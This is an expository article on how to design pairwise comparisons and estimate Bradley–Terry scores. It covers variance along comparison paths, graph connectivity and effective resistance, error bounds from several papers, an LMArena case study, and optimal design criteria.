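Suppose A is 100 times as strong as B, and the designer has m comparisons to estimate the gap. Comparing A and B directly gives a variance of 1/(0.0098m), or about 102/m. Now suppose a third item, C, is ten times as strong as B and a tenth as strong as A. If the designer instead makes m/2 comparisons between A and C and m/2 between C and B, each estimated gap has a variance of about 24.2/m. The errors are independent, so the variance of their sum is about 48/m, less than half the variance from comparing A and B directly.

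A second intermediate item makes things worse. With two evenly spaced items, each step has a ratio of 4.64 and receives m/3 comparisons, and the total variance is about 62/m. For a total ratio R divided into k equal steps, the formula is

variance ≈ (k²/m) × (R^(1/k) + 2 + R^(−1/k)).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is 1 divided by the information from one comparison, and it falls as the steps get smaller. The factor k² rises because k errors add up and each step receives only 1/k of the comparisons.

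| Intermediate items | Ratio at each step | Variance times m | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 | Chance of an infinite estimate when m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 102 | 408 | 37% |
| 1 | 10 | 48 | 194 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.64 | 62 | 247 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 88 | 351 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.51 | 123 | 491 | 0.6% |

With four intermediate items, the path is so long that direct comparison is better. Minimising the formula over k gives an ideal step ratio of about 11, at which the stronger item wins 92% of the time. If the total ratio is below about 28, direct comparison beats using even a perfectly placed intermediate item. A long series of near-ties is therefore a poor way to measure a single gap. Shorter steps make more sense if the experimenter also needs the intermediate items' scores, since the same comparisons help estimate those too.

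The intermediate item must also be fairly close to the middle. If C is half as strong as A and 50 times as strong as B, splitting the comparisons evenly gives a variance of about 113/m, which is worse than comparing A and B directly. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of the scores in advance, perhaps from an earlier ranking or a small pilot.

The variance formula is an approximation for large m. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, warn that designs based on Fisher information may be unreliable when there are few responses, as is common in surveys. They split the error into a random part, a bias and a remainder, and find that the bias and remainder matter most in small samples. With 100 direct comparisons, for example, B has a 37% chance of never winning, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap infinite (see the final column of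 the table). Adding one intermediate item reduces the risk of an infinite estimate to 1.7%, so its advantage in small samples is larger than the variances suggest.

How often this matters depends on how unequal the items are. Li and colleagues regard win probabilities above 0.99, which correspond to ratios above 99, as fairly rare in practice. If they are right, a single intermediate item will usually be enough.

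*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) finds that when scores are spread out, the effective sample size for an item depends on how many items have similar scores, not on the total number of items.

Suppose 1,000 items have scores 0.1 apart, and judges compare an item in the middle once with each of the other 999. If the other scores are known, these 999 comparisons provide about as much information as 39 comparisons with items of equal strength. About 90% of that information comes from the 60 items within three score units of the middle item, which corresponds to strength ratios of up to about 20. The other 939 comparisons provide only about 10%.

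### A path with two peaks

Limiting the ratio of strengths within each compared pair makes the scores learnable, but some other uses of comparisons can still be extremely slow. Fotakis and colleagues study how to draw one item at random, with probability proportional to its strength, using only comparisons.

The simplest way to do this is a random walk that starts at any item. At each step, the program draws a pair from the sampling distribution Q and compares the two items. If the current item is in the pair and loses, the walk moves to the winner. Otherwise it stays put. In the long run, the walk spends time at each item in proportion to the item's strength. To obtain an exact draw, the program can use coupling from the past, which runs a walk from every item, using the same comparisons for all of them, until the walks merge.

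Their example of failure is a path with strong items at both ends and weak items in the middle, where no compared pair differs in strength by more than a factor of 2. For example, 20 items could have strengths 512, 256 and so on down to 1, then from 1 back up to 512. The walk is twice as likely to move towards the nearer end as towards the middle, so it tends to stay in one half. If every edge is equally likely to be compared, the walk crosses the middle about once in 39,000 comparisons. The waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the path, and with 40 items and the same ratios, the walk crosses about once in 82 million comparisons.

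Learning the scores of the same items is much easier. If judges spread their comparisons evenly along the path, about 6,500 comparisons are enough to estimate the gap between the two ends with a standard error of 0.5. Doubling the path to 40 items raises this to about 27,300, roughly four times as many, while the waiting time grows by a factor of about 2,100. Fotakis and colleagues give a general bound on the number of comparisons needed, which grows like n⁴ on a path. Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed limit on the ratio, slightly more than n² log n comparisons make the largest error vanish.

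Fotakis and colleagues use the learned scores to speed up the walk. When the walk is about to move to a stronger item, the program allows the move only with a probability equal to the weaker item's estimated strength divided by the stronger item's. This cancels the walk's tendency to drift towards the ends, so it visits all items about equally often and no longer gets stuck. To correct for this change, the program accepts the final item with a probability equal to its estimated share of the total strength, and otherwise starts again. The total number of comparisons, including those used for learning, grows only polynomially with n.

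Rank Centrality, a popular alternative to maximum likelihood, also uses a random walk. It builds the walk from the observed win rates, calculates the share of time that the walk would spend at each item, and takes these shares as estimates of the strengths. A computer can calculate the shares by solving a set of equations, without waiting for a simulated walk to cross the middle. On a path, the result equals the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the ratio of two neighbouring items' shares equals their observed odds.

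Chen argues that Rank Centrality may do worse than maximum likelihood when compared pairs are similar but the dynamic range is huge. In his example, the scores rise steadily along a line, so the weaker half of the items have exponentially small shares. A tiny absolute error in a share can then be large relative to the share, and taking the logarithm turns it into a large error in the score. Computer rounding adds to the problem. Maximum likelihood avoids this because it estimates the scores directly. Chen questions whether a polynomial number of comparisons would be enough for Rank Centrality, but he does not prove that it must fail.

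### Graphs with locality

In some applications, judges can compare only items that are close together. Chen calls the resulting comparison graphs "graphs with locality". "Close" here refers to position in the graph, such as physical location, not to score. If the items are arranged in order of strength, comparing only nearby items also keeps the strength ratios small.

In the one-dimensional version, n items form a line and each has an edge to every item within r places. Any path between distant items has many steps, which increases the error between them, but there are many such paths and their errors partly cancel out. Chen calculates the combined effect by treating the graph as an electrical network.

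For two items within r places of each other, there are about r short routes between them, so the variance is proportional to 1/r. For distant items, Chen divides the line into about n/r blocks of r items. Neighbouring blocks have about r² edges between them, so the step from one block to the next adds a variance proportional to 1/r². There are about n/r steps, which gives

variance ∝ 1/r + (n/r) × (1/r²) = (1/r) × (1 + n/r²).

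Once r reaches about √n, the term n/r² is at most 1, and comparing distant items is nearly as easy as comparing neighbours. For 10,000 items, r is then about 100 and the graph has about a million edges, 2% of the 50 million in a round robin. A two-dimensional grid has even more routes, so r only has to be about √(log n), which is 3 for 10,000 items, ignoring constants.

However, Chen's theorem for maximum likelihood requires many comparisons on each edge. In the one-dimensional case with r = √n, the minimum is a constant times √n × ln n times the fifth power of the largest compared ratio. For 10,000 items, √n × ln n alone is more than 900. Chen attributes this high requirement to a loose step in the proof and expects that far fewer comparisons would be enough.

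He also proposes a method that has a similar guarantee with as few as one comparison per edge, if the compared ratios stay bounded. It divides the graph into overlapping blocks, estimates the scores in each block separately, and then shifts the blocks so that the items they share have matching scores. The user has to know where the items lie to choose the blocks.

Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in simulations. They used overlapping groups of 50 items, with neighbouring groups sharing five items, and compared every pair within a group ten times. Fitting each group separately and then aligning the results generally gave a smaller error on the worst-estimated item than fitting all the items at once. Part of the difference may come from the ridge penalty in their joint fit, which pulls widely separated groups towards each other.

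## How does the shape of the graph set the cost?

When the compared items are similar in strength, each comparison provides nearly the maximum information of 0.25, and the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the graph. For 100 such items, a path needs more than 30 times as many comparisons as a round robin to reach the same root-mean-square error. A sparse random graph that leaves out 96% of the pairs needs only about 1.5 times as many as the round robin.

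### A bound from the algebraic connectivity

Shah and colleagues measure error as the sum of the squared errors of all n scores, which is n times the square of the root-mean-square error.

If v is the list of errors in the scores, v'Lv is the squared error in the score difference, averaged over the comparisons that judges make. Shah and colleagues prove that, for maximum likelihood, the expected value of v'Lv is at most a constant times n/m for any graph. The graph's shape therefore matters little to someone who only wants to predict further comparisons between the same pairs in the same proportions.

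The shape matters for the scores themselves. The errors sum to zero, so by the definition of the algebraic connectivity λ_2, v'Lv is at least λ_2 times the total squared error. Dividing by λ_2 gives

expected total squared error ≤ C × n / (λ_2 m),

where C depends on the permitted range of scores but not on the graph.

A larger λ_2 makes this bound smaller, but λ_2 cannot exceed 2/(n − 1). Each Q_ij appears twice on the diagonal of the Laplacian, once for i and once for j, and the Q_ij sum to 1, so the diagonal sums to 2. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal, so they also sum to 2. One of them is zero, so the other n − 1 average 2/(n − 1), and λ_2, the smallest of these, cannot exceed their average. The complete graph reaches this limit when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs.

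Even at this limit, the bound is of order n²/m. Shah and colleagues prove that no graph or estimation method can do better than this order in the worst case, once m is large enough. A graph whose λ_2 shrinks no faster than 1/n is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible. With such a graph, doubling the number of items doubles the number of comparisons needed for a given root-mean-square error.

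The table gives their results for six shapes, omitting constant factors. An expander is a graph in which every group of up to half the items has a number of edges leading out of it at least proportional to the group's size. In a constant-degree expander, each item also has a fixed number of partners, however many items there are. A cycle is a path with its two ends joined.

| Graph | Number of edges | λ_2 | Lower bound on total squared error | Upper bound |
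|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | n(n − 1)/2 | 2/(n − 1) | n²/m | n²/m |
| Constant-degree expander | order n | order 1/n | n²/m | n²/m |
| Star | n − 1 | 1/(n − 1) | n²/m | n²/m |
| Path | n − 1 | order 1/n³ | n³/m | n⁴/m |
| Cycle | n | order 1/n³ | n³/m | n⁴/m |
| Barbell | about n²/4 | order 1/n³ | n³/m | n⁴/m |

The barbell has about half of all possible edges, but it is in the same category as the path and the cycle because only one edge connects its two groups. For some other graphs, the upper and lower bounds do not match. On a square grid, where each item has edges to its neighbours in four directions, the lower bound is n²/m and the upper bound is n³/m.

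Shah and colleagues checked the pattern in simulations with the Thurstone model, averaging 40 trials for each point. They generated the true scores in six ways, including the cases they expected to be hardest for the complete graph and for the star, based on their proof. These two graphs had the lowest errors, and the path and barbell had the highest. For the complete graph and the star, the error stayed proportional to n²/m even in these hard cases.

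Shah and colleagues also tried five graphs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site: the complete graph, an expander, a grid, a barbell and a path. They recruited 140 workers for each of three tasks (judging the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs, and distances between cities) and assigned each worker to one graph at random. They then fitted scores to the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. The complete graph generally gave the smallest error and the path the largest. The test is coarse, because each graph had only about 28 workers per task, and they warn that real answers may depart from the model enough to change the order.

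### The cost for 100 items

The bound uses only λ_2, which describes the hardest pattern of errors to detect. In the barbell, this pattern raises all the scores in one group and lowers all those in the other. Each of the other nonzero eigenvalues also has its own pattern of errors. For near-equal scores and a large m, the error along the pattern for eigenvalue λ_i has a variance of about 4/(m λ_i), where the 4 is 1 divided by the information of 0.25. Adding these up gives

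expected total squared error ≈ (4/m) × (1/λ_2 + 1/λ_3 + … + 1/λ_n).

The sum in brackets is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Laplacian's pseudo-inverse. The Laplacian has a zero eigenvalue, so it has no ordinary inverse, and the pseudo-inverse is used instead.

For 100 items, with comparisons spread evenly over the edges, the trace and the resulting number of comparisons are as follows.

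| Graph | Compared pairs | Trace | Comparisons for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 4,950 | 4,900 | 20,000 |
| Random graph, ten partners per item | 500 | 5,400 | 22,000 |
| Random graph, four partners per item | 200 | 7,200 | 29,000 |
| Ten reference items, each compared with the other 90 | 900 | 8,100 | 32,000 |
| Star | 99 | 9,700 | 39,000 |
| Barbell | 2,451 | 68,500 | 274,000 |
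| Cycle | 100 | 83,300 | 333,000 |
| Path | 99 | 165,000 | 660,000 |

The number of distinct pairs compared is a poor guide to how many comparisons a graph needs. The barbell graph has 25 times as many pairs as the star graph and needs seven times as many comparisons.

The star needs about twice as many comparisons as the complete graph for the same accuracy because the central item takes part in every comparison. That item makes up half of all appearances, so its score becomes far more accurate than it needs to be, while each of the other 99 appears about half as often as it would in a round robin. A laboratory that tests every model against one baseline has the same problem, and it needs even more comparisons if the baseline is much weaker or stronger than the models, since lopsided comparisons provide less information. Using ten reference models instead of one eliminates only some of the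 extra comparisons.

On the path, the hardest errors to detect are gradual ones, in which every score is slightly too high relative to the next. Each comparison covers only one step, where the error is too small to see easily, but these small errors add up over 99 steps.

The table also shows how loose the bound from λ_2 can be. For the path, n/λ_2 is about 10 million, 61 times the trace. The bound treats every pattern of errors as if it were the hardest one to detect, but most patterns on a path are much easier to detect. On the star and the complete graph, no pattern is much harder to detect than the rest, so n/λ_2 and the trace are almost equal.

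### Is the trace the right measure?

The approximation above holds for a fixed graph as m grows, but Shah and colleagues proved a worst-case guarantee for a related task, in which judges report the size of the difference between two items, with Gaussian noise. The best achievable total squared error for that task is a constant times the trace divided by m. They conjectured that the same holds when judges only say which item is better. If they are right, the total squared error for the path, cycle and barbell would be of order n³/m, the lower bound in the table of shapes, instead of n⁴/m.

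Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, settled a closely related question. They assume that judges compare every pair in the graph k times, and they measure the error in the strengths instead of the scores. Since the scale of the strengths is arbitrary, they rescale the vector of estimated strengths to bring it as close as possible to the true vector, then divide the remaining distance by the true vector's length. This relative error equals the sine of the angle between the two vectors.

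For large k, they prove that the best achievable expected squared error is, apart from a constant factor,

(1/k) × trace(pseudo-inverse of L_γ) / (sum of w_i²),

where L_γ is the Laplacian in which each edge has weight 1/(w_i + w_j)². If all strengths are equal, this is proportional to the trace of the ordinary pseudo-inverse. The constant does not depend on the dynamic range. The lower bound also applies close to any particular set of strengths, so a method cannot escape it by knowing roughly where the answer lies.

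Their method takes the logarithm of the observed odds on each edge and fits scores to these by least squares, giving noisier edges less weight. If one item won every comparison with another, the method replaces its win rate with 1 − 1/(2k) to keep the log odds finite.

This result confirms the role of the trace when every pair has plenty of comparisons, but does not fully prove the conjecture. The relative error in the strengths depends mostly on the strongest items, and converting it to error in the scores adds a factor that depends on the dynamic range. Hendrickx and colleagues also do not establish how large k has to be. They conjecture that their formula, without the factor 1/k, gives the number of comparisons per pair at which recovery becomes possible.

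### Effective resistance: the error for one pair

The error can vary widely between pairs, which a total over all items doesn't show. On a path, for example, the error is smaller for neighbouring items than for the two ends. In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues worked out the error for a single pair by treating the comparison graph as an electrical circuit, assuming k comparisons on every edge.

For items with nearly equal scores, the observed log odds on each edge estimate one score difference with a variance of 4/k. When several routes connect i and j, least squares combines the log odds along all of them to estimate theta_i − theta_j. The weight of each edge in that estimate equals the current, in amperes, that would flow through it if every edge were a one-ohm resistor and one ampere entered at i and left at j.

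The errors on different edges are independent, so the variance of the estimate is 4/k times the sum of the squared currents. In a network of one-ohm resistors carrying one ampere in total, that sum is the effective resistance between i and j, the resistance of the single resistor that could replace the whole network between those two points. Writing R_ij for the effective resistance gives

variance of the estimated score difference ≈ 4 R_ij / k.

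If three items A, B and C are compared k times per pair, the direct edge from A to B has a resistance of 1, and the route through C has a resistance of 2. In parallel, their combined resistance is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Two thirds of the current takes the direct edge and one third goes through C, so the squared currents on the three edges are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which also sum to 2/3. Comparing A and B with C therefore reduces the variance of the estimated difference between A and B by a third.

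Resistances in series add, which is why errors accumulate along a path. Parallel routes reduce the resistance, which is why well-connected graphs do better.

If a fixed budget of m comparisons is spread evenly over the edges and the items are nearly equal, the variance of a pair's estimated difference, averaged over the compared pairs, is 4(n − 1)/m in every graph, or 396/m for 100 items. This is why the average error v'Lv does not depend on the shape. The shape does affect accuracy for pairs that are not compared directly. The complete graph has no such pairs. With 100 items, the variance is 792/m for two non-central items in a star, about 10,600/m for two items on opposite sides of the barbell (neither at an end of the connecting edge), and 39,200/m for the two ends of the path.

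Hendrickx and colleagues proved that, for strengths within a fixed dynamic range and a large k, the relative error of their 2019 method is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most of the order of the square root of the largest resistance divided by k. No method can achieve an error of lower order than the square root of the average resistance divided by k. The average resistance is proportional to the trace, so the error for single pairs and the total error depend on the same quantity.

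In their simulations, the error also tracked the average resistance. On three-dimensional grids, where λ_2 keeps falling as the grid grows but the average resistance stays bounded, the error levelled off. On square grids, it grew roughly like √(log n), as expected from the resistance. The theory needs a large k, but in simulations with random graphs of 100 items, the error fell in proportion to 1/√k even when k was small.

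Using resistance also narrows the gap Shah and colleagues left for square grids. The average resistance in a square grid grows like log n, so with plenty of comparisons per edge, the total squared error is of order n² log n / m. A square grid is therefore only a logarithmic factor worse than the best graph.

### Why a sparse graph can nearly match a round robin

Suppose every item has the same number of partners, d. If judges make m comparisons among n items, each item appears in 2m/n of them whether d is 4 or 99. A sparse graph therefore gives each item as much data as a dense one, but concentrates that data on a few partners whose own scores are uncertain. The extra error in the estimated scores depends on how quickly this uncertainty averages out.

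In a random graph where each item is compared with four others, current entering at one item spreads over four edges, then about 12, then about 36. By the third step, each edge carries so little current that it adds almost nothing to the sum of squares that gives the resistance. Nearly all the resistance between two distant items therefore comes from the edges within a few steps of either one.

The total follows from a short calculation. Let r be the resistance of one branch leading out of an item into the rest of a large graph. The branch consists of a one-ohm edge followed by d − 1 similar branches in parallel, so r = 1 + r/(d − 1), which gives

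r = (d − 1) / (d − 2).

For large n, this is also the cost of the random graph relative to the complete graph. The factor is 2 for three partners per item, 1.5 for four and 1.125 for ten. In the table for 100 items, the factors are slightly smaller, about 1.47 for four partners and 1.10 for ten. With two partners, the formula divides by zero. A connected graph with two partners per item is a cycle, where current between any two items has only two paths.

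Random graphs with at least three partners per item are almost always expanders when n is large, so a designer doesn't need a special construction. Shah and colleagues used an explicit construction from Gabber and Galil in their experiments. They recommend low-degree expanders when comparisons are limited, since comparing every pair even once takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Drawing 200 pairs at random from 100 items leaves the graph disconnected about 84% of the time. Giving every item four random partners uses the same number of comparisons and almost always connects the graph.

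These figures assume that the items have similar strengths. If strengths vary widely, many randomly chosen pairs will be lopsided, which can outweigh the benefit of short paths between items.

### A bound for any graph

The resistance formula is exact only as the number of comparisons on each edge grows while the graph stays fixed. In large data sets, n is often large and most pairs have few comparisons or none. Han and colleagues prove a guarantee for this setting. They give each edge a conductance equal to its number of comparisons, so that R_ij already takes the amount of data into account. The algebraic connectivity of the graph with these weights, written Λ here, equals m λ_2. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², every pair of items satisfies

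error in the estimated score difference ≤ C × [ √(R_ij ln n) + (ln n)² / Λ ],

provided that the dynamic range stays bounded and Λ grows faster than (ln n)².

The term with R_ij is the random error for the pair, and the factor ln n lets the bound hold for all pairs at once. The term with Λ is the same for every pair. It is the remainder left by the resistance formula because the log-likelihood is not exactly quadratic. Multiplying every count by 100 divides the random error by 10 and the remainder by 100, so with enough data the random error is usually larger.

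The random error is usually larger than the remainder, but not always. Suppose judges compare each of two central items L times with each of n − 2 other items. The two central items are then connected by n − 2 parallel routes, each with a resistance of 2/L, so the resistance between them is 2/((n − 2)L). Adding more items therefore shrinks the random error towards zero, but the remainder stays at about (ln n)²/L for any n, because Λ does not grow with n.

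Han and colleagues prove that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors for graphs of this kind, so the remainder is not just an artefact of the proof. Each added item has its own unknown score, which must be estimated from only 2L comparisons. This causes small biases that can all have the same sign, so they do not cancel. With 1,000 other items of similar strength and L = 50, the resistance formula gives a standard error of only 0.013 for the difference between the central items. Even without the logarithmic factors, the remainder is on the scale of 1/L, or 0.02, so the standard error alone could make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

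In well-connected graphs the resistance takes a simple form. If judges compare each pair at most once, and items i and j take part in d_i and d_j comparisons, Han and colleagues show that

1/d_i + 1/d_j − 2m_ij/(d_i d_j) ≤ R_ij ≤ (1 + 1/Λ)(1/d_i + 1/d_j) − 2m_ij/(d_i d_j),

where m_ij is 1 if judges compare the pair and 0 otherwise. When Λ is large, the two sides are nearly equal. The accuracy for a pair then depends almost entirely on how many comparisons each of the two items has had, and hardly at all on the route between them. In a poorly connected graph, counting comparisons per item can be badly misleading.

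For a pair chosen in advance, the estimated difference also follows a normal distribution when the random error is large enough relative to the remainder. An analyst can then weight each edge by the information in its comparisons and calculate a confidence interval from the resulting resistance.

### Can extra comparisons make the estimate worse?

Real comparison graphs are rarely even, because popular items attract more comparisons. Extra comparisons in one part of the graph cannot increase the random error in the scores elsewhere. By Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, adding a resistor to a circuit never raises the resistance between any two points, and similarly, adding comparisons never lowers Λ.

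Several earlier guarantees nevertheless became weaker as comparisons were added. The main term in the bound by Li and colleagues on the largest error is proportional to

(1/λ_2) × (largest number of partners) / (smallest number of partners),

where λ_2 here belongs to the graph in which every edge has weight 1. Take 100 items with ten random partners each, and then compare one of them with everyone. That item now has 99 partners, while some items still have ten, so the ratio rises from 1 to 9.9. The algebraic connectivity rises by at most 1, from a little over 4. The main term therefore becomes roughly eight times as large, although the data set contains everything it did before and 89 extra pairs.

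Yang and Ma prove a guarantee that additional comparisons cannot weaken. If Λ is large enough compared with ln n and the dynamic range, then with high probability

largest error on any item ≤ C × (dynamic range) × (ln n)^(3/2) / √Λ.

The bound depends on the graph only through Λ, so adding comparisons can only improve it. The bound holds even if someone chooses the extra pairs after seeing the first results.

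The proof considers the items whose scores are too high, with errors that exceed the median error by more than t. When Λ is large, judges have made many comparisons between this group and the rest. Maximum likelihood can overrate the whole group only if its items won more of those comparisons than their true scores predict, which is very unlikely for a large group. Yang and Ma show that raising t by a step of order √(ln n / Λ) times the dynamic range removes at least three quarters of the group. The group starts with half the items, so it is empty after about log_4 n steps, which is five for 1,000 items. The largest error is therefore only a few steps above the median. The same argument covers scores that are too low.

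Yang and Ma compare their bound with earlier ones in a setting where each pair enters the graph with a probability between p and q. Several earlier results either have a factor of q/p in the error or require q/p to stay limited. Under these results, comparing some pairs more often than the guaranteed minimum p appears to hurt accuracy. Yang and Ma's bound depends only on p, but it has an extra factor of ln n compared with the best results for even sampling.

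Extra comparisons cannot make the estimates worse, but a designer with a fixed budget has to take comparisons from some pairs to add them to others. This can make the estimates worse even when the graph gains edges. For example, moving comparisons from a star to fill in all the pairs within two clusters adds thousands of edges but makes the estimates less accurate.

Yang and Ma illustrate the role of Λ with three graphs on 64 items. The first is complete, the second divides the items into four groups of 16 and compares only items from different groups, and the third does the same with two groups of 32. With the same number of comparisons per edge, the three graphs gave different errors, but when Yang and Ma plotted the errors against Λ, the three curves coincided. The graphs have 2,016, 1,536 and 1,024 edges, and algebraic connectivities of 64, 48 and 32 before counting repeated comparisons.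 Connectivity per edge is almost the same in all three, so for a fixed total number of comparisons, the designer could leave out half the pairs with almost no increase in error.

### Rank Centrality

Yang and Ma's guarantee also covers Rank Centrality, which estimates strengths from a random walk. From item i, the walk moves to item j with probability equal to the number of times j beat i divided by a constant, and otherwise stays at i. The constant is the same for every item and at least as large as the most comparisons any item has had, so the probabilities of moving never add up to more than 1.

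To see why this recovers the strengths, suppose the win rates equal the true probabilities and the walk spends a share of its time at each item in proportion to its strength. For each comparison between i and j, the flow from i to j is then proportional to

w_i × w_j / (w_i + w_j),

and the flow from j to i is the same. The flows cancel on every edge, so the shares stay constant.

Until recently, theory suggested that Rank Centrality was much more sensitive to the graph than maximum likelihood. The older guarantee for Rank Centrality depends on how quickly its random walk mixes and how much the number of comparison partners varies between items. With a fixed number of comparisons per edge, Hendrickx and colleagues calculated that this guarantee allows the relative error to grow as √n on a star, while their own method's error does not grow with n. On two complete graphs joined by a long path,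 the guarantee allows the error to grow as n^3.5, compared with √n for their method.

Simulations suggested that the problem lay in the proof. In their 2020 paper, Hendrickx and colleagues compared Rank Centrality with several least-squares methods on square grids, three-dimensional grids and random graphs, with 100 or 125 items and strengths between 1 and 20. The methods differed by only a few per cent. The older theory predicts that Rank Centrality will do clearly worse on the three-dimensional grid, but they found no such disadvantage.

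They made Rank Centrality fail, but only with an unusual graph. They placed items on a line with steeply rising strengths and linked two of the strong items through about 50 weak ones. The weak items provide many routes between the two strong ones, but Rank Centrality's random walk spends little time at them. Rank Centrality estimated the difference between the two strong items about ten times less accurately than weighted least squares did. Yang and Ma's guarantee allows for such cases because it weakens as the dynamic range grows.

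### The same number of votes, arranged in two ways

LMArena is a website where people see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Yang and Ma used its votes to test whether the arrangement of comparisons matters when every model receives the same number of them. They took the 30 models with the most comparisons, dropped ties, and set aside 20% of the votes on each pair to fit reference scores. They drew two data sets from the remaining votes and repeated the whole procedure 200 times.

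Yang and Ma started both data sets from the same random graph of 150 comparisons, in which each of the 30 models had ten partners. They then expanded each data set in ten steps. For local repetition, they divided the models into ten groups of three and added five comparisons to every pair within a group at each step. For global linking, they added ten new random pairings of all 30 models at each step. Both data sets ended with 1,650 comparisons, and every model took part in 110 of them.

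The median value of Λ was 8.0 for local repetition and 95.0 for global linking, so the bound, which is proportional to 1/√Λ, is about 3.5 times smaller for global linking. Under global linking, both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality came closer to the reference scores on the worst-estimated model, and the two methods performed about equally well.

The typical error probably differs by less than that. If all 30 models were equally strong, the trace formula would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.37 for local repetition and 0.19 for global linking. Local repetition is slightly more accurate for two models in the same group, with a standard error of about 0.22 for their difference, compared with 0.27 under global linking. But 405 of the 435 pairs are of models in different groups. For these pairs, local repetition's standard error is about 0.54, twice that of global linking, because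 only about 140 of its 1,650 comparisons are between groups.

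## How is the best allocation of comparisons calculated?

A designer who knew the scores could calculate the best sampling distribution Q on an ordinary computer. The best Q can differ sharply from an even split. For example, for three items with strengths 1, 10 and 100, the best design never compares the strongest with the weakest. But nobody knows the scores before collecting the data, so the designer must make assumptions about them, and poor assumptions waste comparisons.

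### The information matrix

One comparison between i and j carries Fisher information p_ij(1 − p_ij), written f_ij from here on, about the difference between their scores. To record which difference that is, let x_ij be a list of n numbers with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying x_ij by its own transpose gives an n-by-n table, x_ij x_ij', with 1 on the diagonal for i and for j, −1 where the row of one meets the column of the other, and zeros elsewhere. The information matrix of a design is the average of these tables over the comparisons:

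M = sum over pairs of Q_ij f_ij x_ij x_ij'.

Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe point out in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) that M is a Laplacian with weight Q_ij f_ij on each edge. If one item in a pair is much stronger than the other, their edge has a small weight even if judges compare them often. If all items are equally strong, every f_ij is 0.25 and M is a quarter of the ordinary Laplacian.

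After m comparisons, the variances and covariances of the maximum-likelihood scores are approximately the entries of the pseudo-inverse of M, divided by m. A larger M therefore means smaller errors. But estimating one score difference more precisely usually leaves fewer comparisons for others, so the designer needs a criterion that turns the matrix M into a single number.

### The A, D, E and G criteria

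Statisticians label the usual criteria A, D and E, which stand for average, determinant and extreme (Bailey and Cameron, 2011, *Using graphs to find the best block designs*).

| Criterion | Aim | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Smallest average variance of the score differences, over all pairs | Minimise the sum of 1/eigenvalue over the nonzero eigenvalues of M |
| D | Smallest volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of a confidence interval | Maximise the product of the nonzero eigenvalues |
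| E | Smallest variance for the pattern of errors that is hardest to detect | Maximise the smallest nonzero eigenvalue |
| G | Smallest value, for the worst pair, of the variance of its score difference relative to that of one direct comparison | Minimise the largest f_ij R_ij |

In the last row, R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j when each edge has conductance Q_ij f_ij.

For items of equal strength, A minimises the trace used to compare graphs in the previous section, and E maximises the algebraic connectivity. D maximises the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of M, which a nineteenth-century theorem of Gustav Kirchhoff relates to spanning trees. The product equals n times a sum over all spanning trees of the graph, in which each tree contributes the product of the weights Q_ij f_ij of its n − 1 edges. D therefore favours designs that connect all the items in many ways through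 informative, frequently compared pairs.

The choice of criterion matters. For 100 equally strong items, the next table gives the number of comparisons each of three graphs needs, divided by the number a round robin needs to reach the same value of the criterion.

| Graph | A | D | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Barbell | 14 | 1.06 | 1,290 | 27 |
| Path | 34 | 1.9 | 2,030 | 99 |

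By the D criterion, the barbell is almost as good as a round robin, although a single edge joins its two halves. This bottleneck makes one of the ellipsoid's 99 axes very long, which hardly changes the volume per axis. The star and the path also score the same under D, because each contains exactly one spanning tree, with the same weights. D is convenient for finding the best design, but it's a poor guide for choosing among graphs that fall short of the best, where A or G is safer.

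### Three items

Call the items A, B and C. A triangle has three spanning trees, each of which leaves out one edge, so the D criterion maximises

Q_AB f_AB × Q_BC f_BC + Q_AB f_AB × Q_AC f_AC + Q_BC f_BC × Q_AC f_AC.

With equal strengths, every f is 0.25, so the expression equals (Q_AB Q_BC + Q_AB Q_AC + Q_BC Q_AC)/16. Because the three shares sum to 1, the sum of products in parentheses is largest when the sum of the squared shares is smallest, which happens when each pair gets one third of the budget. The sum of products is then 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a path that splits the budget equally between two pairs.

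Now let A, B and C have strengths 100, 10 and 1. The information is 0.0826 for each adjacent pair and 0.0098 for A and C. Whatever total share the adjacent pairs receive, dividing it evenly between them is best, because that maximises Q_AB × Q_BC and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Write q for the share of each adjacent pair, which leaves 1 − 2q for A and C. The criterion becomes

0.00683 q² + 0.00162 q(1 − 2q) = 0.00359 q² + 0.00162 q.

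This grows with q, so the best q is the largest possible value, one half. All comparisons then go to the adjacent pairs, and none go to the pair of extremes. The A criterion gives the same allocation.

Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, were the first to study the three-item case. The best shares change quickly as the strengths move apart:

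| Strengths of A, B and C | Share of A–B and of B–C | Share of A–C | Extra comparisons if the split is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33.3% each | 33.3% | none |
| 4, 2, 1 | 38.3% each | 23.4% | 1% |
| 9, 3, 1 | 50% each | 0 | 7% |
| 100, 10, 1 | 50% each | 0 | 35% |

The share of comparisons between A and C reaches zero when each item is 2.89 times as strong as the next, so that A is about 8.4 times as strong as C. At that ratio, comparing A and C directly would still be the best way to estimate the gap between them alone. The D criterion leads to a different allocation because it covers all three scores, and comparisons with B also help to estimate B's score.

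### Checking a design and improving it

With more items, the sum over spanning trees has too many terms to maximise by hand. But the logarithm of the determinant is concave in Q, so it has no local peaks below the highest one, and a program can approach the optimum by repeatedly improving the design.

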